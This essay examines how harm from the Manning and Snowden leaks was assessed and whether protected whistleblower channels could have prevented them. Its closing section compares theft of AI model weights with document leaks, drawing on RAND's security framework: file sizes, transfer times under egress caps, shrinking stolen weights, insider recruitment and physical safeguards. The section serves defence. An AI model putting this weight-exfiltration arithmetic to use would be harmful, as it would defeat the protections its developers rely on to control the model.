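A copied document causes harm only if someone hostile obtains it, notices the useful part and acts on it. A worst-case assessment assumes that all three steps happen for every document. A count of known harm includes only the cases where all three happened and an investigator could connect the harm to the leak.

Different measures of the same leak can give very different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak names 1,000 informants, each with a 1 per cent chance of being killed because of it, and that investigators can trace half of such killings to the leak. A worst-case report will list 1,000 people in danger. On average, 10 will be killed because of the leak, and investigators will trace 5 of those deaths to it.

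In the same example, if the risk is 1 per cent, the chance that investigators trace no killings is about e^−5, or 0.7 per cent. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance is e^−0.5, or 61 per cent. Carr's finding of no known deaths is therefore good evidence against the more alarming predictions, provided that his task force could have traced a fair share of any killings. It is weak evidence on whether one or two informants died.

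Protective work also widens the gap between the danger a leak created and the known harm. If the State Department moved an activist abroad and nobody attacked her, the danger may have been real even though the known harm is zero. She may also have lost her home and job, which a count of deaths leaves out.

In January 2014 Flynn told the Senate that the greatest harm from Snowden's leak was "unknown today" but would probably be lives lost on "tomorrow's battlefield" (Defense Intelligence Agency's *Unauthorized Disclosures Have "Caused Grave Damage to Our National Security* (2014)). He gave no date, so the prediction is hard to disprove. Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's own inquiry, was more specific. According to iTnews' *31k Snowden docs reveal gaps in NSA intelligence*, he called 31,000 documents on gaps in American spying the "keys to the kingdom" because they would show countries such as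 Russia and China what the agency did not know. That explains how harm could occur, but only if those countries got the documents.

Officials did report some effects of the published stories. One official told the columnist David Ignatius in 2014 that terrorist groups had turned more to encryption and couriers and that the leak had "poisoned" the NSA's relations with companies. He would not say whether Russia or China had changed their behaviour. The House committee said some disclosures deprived the agencies of intelligence sources that had saved American lives, while others "exacerbated and accelerated existing trends". If terrorists were already adopting encryption, only the acceleration counts as damage from the leak, and nobody has published a way to separate it from the existing trend.

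### What outsiders cannot check

The evidence that would settle these arguments is mostly classified. The DIA's December 2013 report on Snowden is 39 pages long, but the released version has little beyond definitions, a distribution list and a finding that the scope of the compromised knowledge is "staggering". The agency later released another 151 pages of damage assessments to VICE News with everything blacked out. The House committee's examples of "massive damage" are also redacted.

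Agencies have a sound reason to keep evidence of damage secret. To prove that a target changed his telephone after reading a news story, the NSA would have to reveal that it had been listening to the old one. But the same secrecy would make an exaggerated claim hard to check, and officials can choose what to release. According to emptywheel's *Why Can't Jason Leopold Have the Information Mike Rogers Already Leaked*, the administration declassified parts of the DIA report so that lawmakers could use them to discredit Snowden, then withheld most of it from a journalist who asked.

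Secrecy also affected Manning's trial. O'Brien's *Damage Assessments* records that her lawyers asked repeatedly for the task force's work before Lind ordered the government, in March 2012, to say whether the DIA and other agencies held relevant files. BuzzFeed News reported that prosecutors cited the 2011 report selectively while defence lawyers could not read it. Lind kept evidence of actual harm out of the trial until sentencing because she considered it irrelevant to guilt (HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*).

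### The missing benefits

Damage assessments leave out any good a leak does, just as the classification system defines its levels only by the harm that disclosure could cause. The WikiLeaks task force noted that the documents revealed previously undisclosed civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. It recorded this as a risk because the press or an enemy could use the information to weaken support for the wars, though a citizen deciding whether to support them might have counted it as a benefit.

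Barton Gellman raised a similar problem for The Century Foundation. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres after he and a colleague reported that the NSA was breaking into such links. The agency lost an easy source of intelligence, but the companies' customers gained protection from other eavesdroppers as well as the NSA. Gellman asked whether this counts as damage. It does for the NSA, but a full account would have to include the customers' gain.

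Savage lists other benefits, including court rulings on surveillance, the law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and new privacy rules for foreigners. He accepts that the disclosures also made some terrorists and criminals harder to monitor. Whether the benefits outweigh this harm depends partly on whose interests count. Foreigners whose messages the NSA collected gained some privacy, but a critic who considers only American interests would leave that gain out.

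Omitting a leak's benefits from a damage assessment is reasonable when the purpose is to decide which codes, tactics or sources to replace. It becomes misleading when politicians use the same assessment to argue that the leak did more harm than good, because the assessment covers only the harm.

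## Could they have raised their concerns through protected channels?

Manning and Snowden could both have complained through official channels with some legal protection. Manning took one specific complaint to her superiors, who told her to drop it. Snowden says he spoke to more than ten officials, but the House committee that reviewed his case found no evidence of this. The channels were also poorly suited to much of what they objected to, because they existed for reporting people who broke the rules, and senior officials had approved most of these activities.

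### What Manning wanted

In her 2013 court statement, Manning gave a different reason for each main batch she leaked. She thought the military had become "obsessed with capturing and killing human targets on lists", and she hoped the war logs would start a public debate about the wars. She was disturbed by the helicopter crew's apparent pleasure in killing and by the military's failure to give Reuters the recording it had requested. She thought the United States was holding men at Guantanamo whom it believed or knew to be innocent. The diplomatic cables seemed to her to show "backdoor deals", and she wanted diplomacy to be more open.

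An inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, could have looked into the helicopter attack. But no inspector general could have ruled on whether the United States should fight insurgents by killing people named on lists, or whether it should keep its diplomacy secret.

Manning considered whether the leaks would cause harm. She was "absolutely certain" that all the documents except the cables were harmless to the United States. She looked up the cables' distribution tags and decided that releasing them would embarrass diplomats but do no damage. She told WikiLeaks that the war logs no longer contained anything that could identify sources, but they named some Afghan contacts. The Federation of American Scientists called her account of her motives eloquent but noted that she never acknowledged putting anyone at risk. Taliban leaders had said in 2010 that they were searching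 the records for people to punish.

Before uploading the war logs, Manning talked for about five minutes with a woman at the *Washington Post*, who said that senior editors would first have to see the material. Manning left a message for *The New York Times*, which never replied, and thought of visiting *Politico*'s offices, but a blizzard made travel difficult. By then she was looking for a publisher, and in her statement she mentions no approach to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

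### The pamphlet

Manning made her one internal complaint a few weeks later. On 27 February 2010, her brigade learned that Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi literature", and an officer told her to find out who they were. She found no links to militias or terrorists. An interpreter translated the pamphlet, a scholarly critique of corruption in Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government.

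Manning says she took this to the officer in charge of the brigade's operations centre. He and a second officer told her to "drop it" and to help the police find more print shops. She then complained to her section's senior sergeant and the other analysts. Some sympathised, but nobody wanted to act. Fearing that the police would torture the detainees, she sent the papers to WikiLeaks on 5 March, hoping for news coverage before the Iraqi election two days later. WikiLeaks asked for more information and did not publish the papers.

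If her account is accurate, Manning reported a specific, urgent problem to the officers responsible, as she was supposed to, and they ignored it. She mentions no punishment for reporting it, so a stronger ban on reprisals would not have helped. The officers may have been following policy. Frago 242, a 2004 order made public through the war logs, barred American troops from investigating abuse of Iraqis by Iraqi forces unless headquarters directed them to.

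The incident cannot explain the whole leak, because by then Manning had already sent WikiLeaks the war logs, the Iceland cable and the helicopter video.

### What Snowden says he reported

Snowden said in 2013 that he wanted the public to know what the government was doing and to decide whether it should continue. In March 2014 he told the European Parliament that he had reported "clearly problematic programs to more than ten distinct officials". He also invited members of Congress to ask the NSA whether he had questioned its reading of the law.

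The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence asked for the relevant records that August and found nothing to support either claim. It did find two contacts with NSA oversight staff, both about training:

- In June 2012 he visited a training officer at NSA headquarters, upset that he had failed a computer-based course on Section 702, which he thought was rigged. The officer told him that he could retake it and would find all the answers in the course material, and he calmed down.
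- On 5 April 2013 he emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether a course was right to rank executive orders equally with statutes. A lawyer answered three days later that an executive order has the force of law but cannot override a statute. Snowden did not reply.

The email touched on a serious question, since much of the NSA's foreign surveillance rests on an executive order. But Snowden did not mention any programme in it, and he had already been taking documents out for months.

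Snowden may have grumbled to colleagues about surveillance, but he probably never made a formal complaint. He has not publicly named the officials he says he told, and he collected documents for most of a year, when he could easily have kept a copy of a written complaint. Still, the missing record does not prove that he said nothing. Complaints made in conversation often leave no trace, and an official who ignored one would have a reason to forget it. The committee also knew only indirectly what his colleagues remembered.

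Snowden knew inspectors general existed. In November 2006, less than three months after joining the CIA, he contacted its inspector general because he felt his supervisor was targeting him unfairly. The dispute had begun with his concerns about morale and retention among new technical staff, and he later dropped the complaint.

Snowden had also seen how the NSA could react when a contractor went over a manager's head. During the June 2012 argument about a software patch, he copied in a senior executive. The official who managed the contract replied that no contractor should "call out or point fingers at any government manager", whether or not the contractor agreed with the manager. She told him to raise problems with his site's managers "and no one else". The manager he had criticised later said that the message's content was fine and only its distribution was a problem. The exchange was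 not about surveillance, but it is unlikely to have encouraged Snowden to take a bigger complaint outside his chain of command.

### The law when they leaked

The table lists the main rules as described in the committee's review and in DeVine's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), a history from the Congressional Research Service.

| Rule | Who it covered | What they could report | To whom | Did it bar reprisals? |
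|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military whistleblower law (10 U.S.C. 1034) | Members of the armed forces | Violations of law, gross mismanagement, dangers to the public | Congress, inspectors general, the chain of command | Yes |
| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 | Intelligence employees and contractors, but not service members | "Urgent concerns" about intelligence activities | The agency's inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees | No |
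| Defense Department rule 5240.1-R (1982) | Employees and contractors of the department's intelligence agencies | Intelligence activity that may break the law, a presidential order or department policy | The agency's or department's lawyers and oversight officials | Yes, by regulation |
| Contractor statute (10 U.S.C. 2409), before July 2013 | Staff of Defense Department contractors | Violations of law related to a contract, waste, gross mismanagement, dangers to the public | Congress, inspectors general, auditors, contract officials, the Justice Department | Yes |
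| Presidential Policy Directive 19 (October 2012) | Intelligence employees; contractors at most for clearance decisions | Violations of law, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, dangers to the public | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence | Yes |

The military law covered Manning. Snowden was a contractor throughout his time in Hawaii, so the important rules for him were those covering contractors.

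The 1998 Act set out a way for classified complaints to reach Congress safely:

1. The employee or contractor reports an urgent concern to the agency's inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, the person can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the head's security instructions.

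An urgent concern could be a serious abuse or violation of law, a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or a reprisal for reporting such a concern. A "difference of opinion" about public policy did not qualify. A contractor could therefore report a reprisal to Congress, but the Act did not prohibit the employer from retaliating.

### Was Snowden protected?

Snowden has argued that the law did not protect him because he was a contractor. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence replied that it regularly receives disclosures from contractors under the 1998 Act, and that he could have contacted it anonymously. It conceded that the Act did not expressly prohibit reprisals, but cited rule 5240.1-R, which required staff to report questionable intelligence activities and senior leaders to ensure that nobody suffered for doing so. A senior official responsible for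 whistleblowing in the intelligence agencies told committee staff that the rule applied to Snowden and would have helped protect him.

The committee had to insert the words "or contractor" when it quoted the rule's ban on reprisals. The insertion is defensible, because the executive order behind the rule defines an employee to include people acting for an agency. But enforcing a regulation is up to the department that issued it, so a contractor dismissed by his company would have had to rely on the Defense Department to take his side against one of its own agencies.

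The contractor statute would have given Snowden firmer protection, and the committee thought it "likely" covered him. But it mainly protected reports of lawbreaking connected with a contract, and the committee noted that he had made no such claim. Congress had also voted to exclude intelligence contractors from the statute. President Obama signed that change in January 2013, while Snowden was collecting documents, and it took effect in July, after he had left.

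Presidential Policy Directive 19 gave Snowden little more protection. DeVine notes that the directive never mentions contractors and that its training requirement excluded them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reads the directive as protecting contractors from reprisals in clearance decisions. Even on that reading, it would not have stopped Booz Allen Hamilton from firing him.

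A 2010 law was probably the most useful to Snowden. It created an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, who could take complaints from anyone, and it barred reprisals by "any employee in a position to take such actions". DeVine reads the law as covering contractors who complain. It is less clear whether the law would have bound a private company's managers, and it contained no guidance on enforcement.

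Snowden had more protection than he has suggested, but less than the committee implied when it said that the law "afforded him protection". DeVine dates the first specific ban on reprisals against intelligence contractors to January 2018. A contractor who asked a lawyer in 2013 whether he could lose his job for making a complaint would not have received a clear answer.

### The earlier NSA complainants

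Snowden told the European Parliament that some colleagues had warned him about what had happened to earlier NSA complainants. The best known is Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official. After the 2001 attacks, Drake told his superiors, the agency's lawyers and congressional investigators that the NSA was spying on Americans illegally. He also said the agency was wasting money on a data system called Trailblazer.

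In 2002 three retired NSA officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general. Diane Roark, a former House Intelligence Committee staff member, joined them, and Drake helped the auditors. The audit supported much of their criticism, and the NSA later abandoned the system. But in 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of all five while looking for the source of a *New York Times* story about warrantless surveillance. None was charged as the source.

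Drake had separately been talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten in June 2011, just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour charge of exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge gave him a year's probation.

Drake was charged over documents he had kept and statements he made to the FBI, not over his complaints, so his case does not clearly prove that complaining led to prosecution. The searches of the other four homes are stronger evidence for Snowden's side, because those people had used the official channel. John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, even though the office was meant to protect complainants.

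The channel also worked better for complaints about waste than for complaints about surveillance. Auditors could measure the waste on Trailblazer, but the surveillance continued because the president had authorised it.

### Reporting a programme that officials had approved

The phone-records programme, the subject of the *Guardian*'s first story, had even more approval. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's call records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, had repeatedly accepted this argument since 2006. The congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme, and Congress had renewed the statute in 2011.

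If Snowden had reported the programme to the NSA's inspector general in 2012, the inspector general would have compared the collection with the court's orders and probably found that it broadly complied. The complaint might then have looked like a policy disagreement. If Snowden had gone on to the intelligence committees, he would have been reporting something they had already accepted.

Two appeals courts later found that the officials had misread the law. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The judges reasoned that records were not relevant to an investigation merely because they might prove useful in a future one. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. In September 2020, in *United States v. Moalin*, the appeals court for the western states also found the programme had been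 illegal and said it may well have been unconstitutional. It still upheld the convictions of four men who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group, finding that the phone records had not tainted the evidence against them.

The rulings show that a complaint about this programme would have been justified but would probably have failed, because the people receiving it had relied on the same mistaken reading of the law. Neither ruling concerned PRISM, upstream collection or spying on foreign governments, so they do not vindicate Snowden's other disclosures.

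James Clapper's testimony in March 2013 fits the 1998 Act better. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and he answered, "No, sir." The Act defined a false statement to Congress as an urgent concern, so Snowden could have reported it without challenging the court's reading of the law. But Wyden already knew the true answer. He had warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules had prevented him from giving details.

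The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2014 that the oversight committees had not understood or represented the full range of public concern about surveillance. Wyden's experience supports this, although it also shows that at least one member shared the concern and was outvoted. Better protection for people who complain would not solve this problem. The 2015 law that ended the bulk collection came closer to solving it, because it let the surveillance court hear outside lawyers and required the government to publish the court's significant rulings, at least in summary.

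### Were they whistleblowers?

The House committee concluded that Snowden was not a whistleblower, because the law protects people who report to authorised recipients, not people who give classified documents to the press. This is legally correct, and it applies equally to Manning. Their supporters use the word in its ordinary sense, to mean anyone who exposes wrongdoing by any route.

The ordinary sense of "whistleblower" fits some of the documents and not others, so a single answer about Manning or Snowden can't cover all of the hundreds of thousands of documents. The order to Verizon exposed a programme that two courts later found illegal. The papers on the Iraqi detainees would have exposed an abuse if WikiLeaks had published them. Wrongdoing is much harder to find in an ambassador's frank description of a foreign minister, or in the NSA's spying on a hostile army.

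### How the law has changed

Congress put the directive's protections into statute in July 2014 and allowed employees to report directly to the intelligence committees. That law did not mention contractors either, and it was the 2018 law that protected their jobs. According to PolicyRisk's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, by April 2026 the statute barred reprisals against contractors' employees who reported to a supervisor, an inspector general or an intelligence committee. It would now be much clearer to a contractor in Snowden's position whether the law protected his job.

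Enforcement is still weak. Under the 2012 directive, an agency head must consider an inspector general's recommendation to undo a reprisal, but need not accept it. DeVine adds that the 2014 law gives people no right to sue over the loss of a clearance, which intelligence workers usually need to do their jobs.

In August 2019, an intelligence employee used the protected channel to report concerns about President Trump's dealings with a foreign leader. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies tried to pass the complaint to Congress, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back. The Justice Department had advised him that it was not an urgent concern, partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. The inspector general then told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress has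 since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The complaint reached Congress without a bulk leak of documents, but it concerned one episode rather than a policy that Congress had accepted.

On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would bring intelligence contractors back under the contractor whistleblower statute (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 20 July, but its definition of a protected person leaves out the intelligence agencies (Congressional Record, 2026). FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported that the two chambers would have to settle the difference.

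The House scheduled a vote on an amended version of the Senate bill for 30 November (Newsroom America, *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills*, 2026), but postponed it after a member objected that too few members were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). Even the version the Senate passed in May would have done little for a complaint like Snowden's, because most of the disclosures it protects must relate to a contract or grant.

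Other developments in 2026 may discourage complaints. In August a watchdog found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lacked the required provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner's *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, 2026). The administration was considering using such agreements much more widely across the government, and Virginia Democrats responded with a bill to let whistleblowers sue if agencies disciplined them for breaking one (Wagner's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

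On 20 November an executive order told contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to follow its instructions on what to withhold, according to Will's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (2026). The order doesn't cover disclosures by contractors' employees. But if an employee tells a congressional committee about a problem, the order may make it harder for the committee to get the company's records to check the claim.

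### Would better channels have prevented the leaks?

DeVine sets out the usual argument for better channels. Intelligence staff who trust a channel are more likely to use it, and those who don't may release classified information outside it. This is plausible in general, but applying it to Manning and Snowden requires four premises:

- They objected to something that a channel could deal with.
- They would have trusted the channel enough to use it.
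- The response would have satisfied them.
- Once satisfied, they would not have leaked the other documents.

All four have to hold for the argument to hold. If each had a 60 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 13 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Protected channels suited Manning's objection to the detention of the printers in Iraq and, in principle, Snowden's objection to the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They did not suit Manning's wider objections to the wars and to secret diplomacy, or Snowden's objection to the scale of foreign surveillance.

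Better law would have helped most by giving insiders more trust in the protected channels. A clear ban on reprisals might have persuaded Snowden to complain, especially if the FBI had not searched William Binney's house. The ban would have had to be in place early, because the House Intelligence Committee's dates have him already downloading documents in bulk in July 2012. Manning trusted her superiors enough to complain once, but their response gave her little reason to try again.

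No response through protected channels would probably have satisfied Manning or Snowden, because both wanted the public to know and to decide. Channels for classified complaints are designed to keep information among people with clearances, so even a sympathetic inspector general could not have given them a public debate. An investigation that ended the phone-records programme in secret might have resolved Snowden's objection to the programme itself, but it would have left the public unaware that the programme had existed.

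The size of the leaks is the strongest evidence against the last premise. Someone who wants to expose a particular wrong usually needs only a few documents to prove it. The order to Verizon, only a few pages long, helped persuade the New York court that the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, had the right to sue. In February 2013, a few months before the leak, the Supreme Court had rejected another surveillance case because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them. Snowden therefore had reason to take some documents as proof, but this doesn't explain why he took so many.

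A leaker acting on conscience may still have reasons to copy in bulk. Manning thought the wrong lay in a pattern that no single report could show, and she wanted people to study the war logs over a long period. A leaker may also expect only one chance to copy anything, or prefer to let journalists decide what matters. And once a download tool is running, copying everything takes less effort than choosing documents. Better reporting channels would not remove any of these reasons, though limits on copying would remove the last one.

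Manning's complaint about the pamphlet best supports the argument. Around the same time, she began looking through the Guantanamo files, after wondering whether the detained Iraqis might end up there. About three weeks later, she started copying the main body of cables. If the officers had taken her seriously, she might have stopped. WikiLeaks already had about two-thirds of the records in her four main collections, but stopping then would have kept the other third from leaking.

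## How does copying model weights differ from copying documents?

Someone who copies a tenth of a document archive can still do a lot of good or harm with it, but a tenth of an AI model usually doesn't work at all. Weights are therefore easier to protect on a network than the cables Manning copied, but a successful theft is worse because a complete copy gives the thief nearly everything the model can do.

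### Where developers keep the weights

Training a large model can take months, so the training software regularly saves the weights as a checkpoint to prevent a crash from wiping out the work. The later checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. When training ends, the developer moves the final weights to central storage. Servers load them from there into their chips' memory, then run the model to answer users' questions, which is called inference.

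The American research organisation RAND (2024) identified five environments where developers need to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. Each may have its own copy. RAND also warned about untracked copies, such as leftover checkpoints or a duplicate that a researcher made for one experiment and forgot to delete.

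Automated services, such as training jobs and inference servers, do most of the reading of model weights. Some staff also need the weights. Researchers who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) have to change them, and people who study a model's inner workings commonly use software that gives them full read access. Administrators who run the storage may be able to copy the files without using the model.

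Most other employees need only the model's answers, which they can get without access to the weights. A developer can therefore keep the weights from most of its staff without stopping their work. The Army could not have done this with the war logs, because intelligence analysts have to read documents to use them. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

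### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

RAND counts one, perhaps two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites Meta's Llama, which leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose leak became public in January 2024.

Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and deleting one stolen copy doesn't remove the others. A developer can block a user who misuses its online service, but whoever holds the weights can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. Nobody can recall a leaked document either, but a government can make some documents less useful by changing a code or moving an informant. A developer can't change how a stolen model behaves, and the copy loses value only as better models appear.

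A thief also avoids the cost of training, which estimates cited by RAND put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

A thief needs suitable hardware to run stolen weights. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), requires computing on the scale of a data centre. An employee who stole a model of that size could not run it at home, but a large company or a government could run it in a data centre.

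### Half an archive and half a model

The total harm from leaked documents is roughly the sum of the harm each would cause by itself. Half of an archive, chosen at random, would do about half the harm on average. A few documents usually account for much of the total, so a small leak can still be serious if it includes them.

Model weights depend on each other because a language model passes text through dozens of layers in turn, and each layer uses its own part of the weights. A thief with only the first half of the layers would lack the weights that turn the intermediate results into words. Jason Clinton, chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that a thief who obtained the whole file would have the complete model. Clinton estimated that he spent almost half his working time protecting this one file.

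A model's weights may be stored as a set of files rather than a single one. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model, lists 96 numbered files of about 17 GB each. "Open-weight" means that the developer lets anyone download the weights.

Some partial copies could also be useful. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many interchangeable blocks. Kimi K3 has 896 of these blocks and uses 16 at a time, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. A thief who copied the parts that every token uses and a good selection of the blocks might get a weaker but working model. RAND thought that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities but doubted that 1 per cent would be of much use.

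Stopping a thief halfway through copying a model may save nearly all of the model's value, whereas stopping one halfway through copying an archive saves only about half the documents.

### How large is a trillion-parameter model?

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. Developers commonly use two bytes (16 bits), one byte or half a byte.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. Manning's war logs fitted on one disc, but these weights would fill about 1,430 CDs of 700 MB, and weights compress far less well than text. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to move the file. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time, could make this take far longer, such as 100 days at 10 GB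 a day.

Several models released in 2026 are about this size. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which akmaier discusses in *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*, has 1.02 trillion. Xiaomi trained it in a format that uses one byte per parameter, so its weights should take up about 1.02 TB.

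We can check the formula against the published size of Kimi K3. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called it the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the formula gives 1.4 TB, about 10 per cent below the roughly 1.56 TB that iGeeksBlog reports. Kimi K3's four-bit format also stores a one-byte scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which raises the estimate to 1.49 TB. The remaining difference is probably due to parts of the model that Moonshot AI stored more precisely.

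A thief may not need the full-size file. Converting a model from 16 bits per parameter to four cuts its size on disk by about 75 per cent, according to Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), and RAND says four-bit versions perform decently. The table shows the effect of this reduction.

| What the thief copies | Size | CDs | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
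| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 2,230 | 3.5 hours | 156 days |
| Trillion-parameter example | 1 TB | 1,430 | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| Four-bit version of the example | 500 GB | 710 | 1.1 hours | 50 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 GB | 180 | 17 minutes | 12.5 days |

RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, copying the 1 TB model in the example would take only ten days under a cap of 10 GB a day. Kimi K3 already uses four bits per weight, so a thief would be less able to shrink it.

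### Limiting what leaves the network

RAND describes a much tighter limit for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. A server would accept any code but return only 400 KB of results an hour. That is 3.5 GB a year, so copying 1 TB would take about 285 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take 1 TB, but 50 working together would need only 20 months, so it also makes sense to limit the number of accounts, as RAND recommends.

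The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. RAND's proposal for high-security systems shows why they might disagree. It would cap the total data leaving a protected system each year at a small share of the model's size, such as 5 per cent, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model.

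A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a limit of 50 GB a year allows about 400 tokens a second. That is enough for only eight people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. The limit would suit a research server, but a popular public service would need either very many separate protected systems or a looser limit.

A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor asks the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. This requires no help from an insider, though the imitation may be weaker than the original.

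### Someone with access to the storage

Egress limits don't stop a person who can plug in a drive or remove one. A portable drive that writes 500 MB a second would copy 1 TB in about 33 minutes. Snowden says he used memory cards of a kind that can now hold 1 TB. At 100 MB a second, one would fill in under three hours.

Encryption protects the files on a stolen drive, because they are unreadable without the key. But the key is much smaller than the weights. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption, which uses a key of only 32 bytes, short enough to write down by hand. Many experts thought a side-channel attack, which picks up signals such as a machine's electricity use, would be too slow for stealing a whole model. A thief could still use one to steal the key, and would then need only the encrypted file. Inference servers also have to decrypt the weights to use them, so somebody who controls a server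 may not need to steal the key.

RAND's physical measures therefore restrict people and devices. To protect against insiders, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route to the machines, and for regular searches for unauthorised devices. To protect against foreign intelligence services, it would ban phones and USB sticks near the machines and remove the USB ports or seal them with epoxy. Even two people together should not be able to get in without further approval.

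### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the later work on protecting weights stems from RAND's framework. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights. They range from exploiting known software bugs to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class.

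| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Log who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Keep weights on servers, never laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Several people must approve a full copy |
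| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware that limits output |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. Manning and Snowden would both belong at level 3. RAND says level 2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. A company could therefore meet level 2 in full and still have little protection against its own staff.

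Insider theft can involve several of the 38 attack vectors listed in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Snowden's use of a colleague's certificate resembles social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. Manning's backup disc resembles another vector, stealing a less secure extra copy.

A government can also recruit an insider, and RAND points out that the government's agents don't have to say who they work for. They might tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that they are campaigning for openness. An employee acting on conscience could then give the weights to a foreign intelligence service without knowing it.

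The levels are based on expert judgement, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

### Could leaking weights inform the public?

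An AI company's employee might leak a model's weights to inform the public, as Manning and Snowden did with documents, perhaps so that outsiders could check whether the model is as safe as the company says. Researchers with the weights could examine the model's inner workings and repeat their tests without the company changing the model or blocking their accounts.

Supporters of open-weight models have made related arguments. A Stanford University policy brief quoted by VentureBeat said that open models improve transparency and reduce market concentration, and found little evidence that they add much risk beyond that of closed models or existing technology. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that openness usually makes software more secure because anyone can inspect it. Both were defending models that developers choose to release, not leaks by employees.

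Heather Frase of Georgetown University gave VentureBeat a counterargument. Unsafe open-source software usually harms the people who install it, she said, but the people most at risk from open weights are often not users, such as victims of deepfake fraud. Clinton said that Anthropic worried less about its intellectual property than about powerful models reaching dangerous people, but he agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks.

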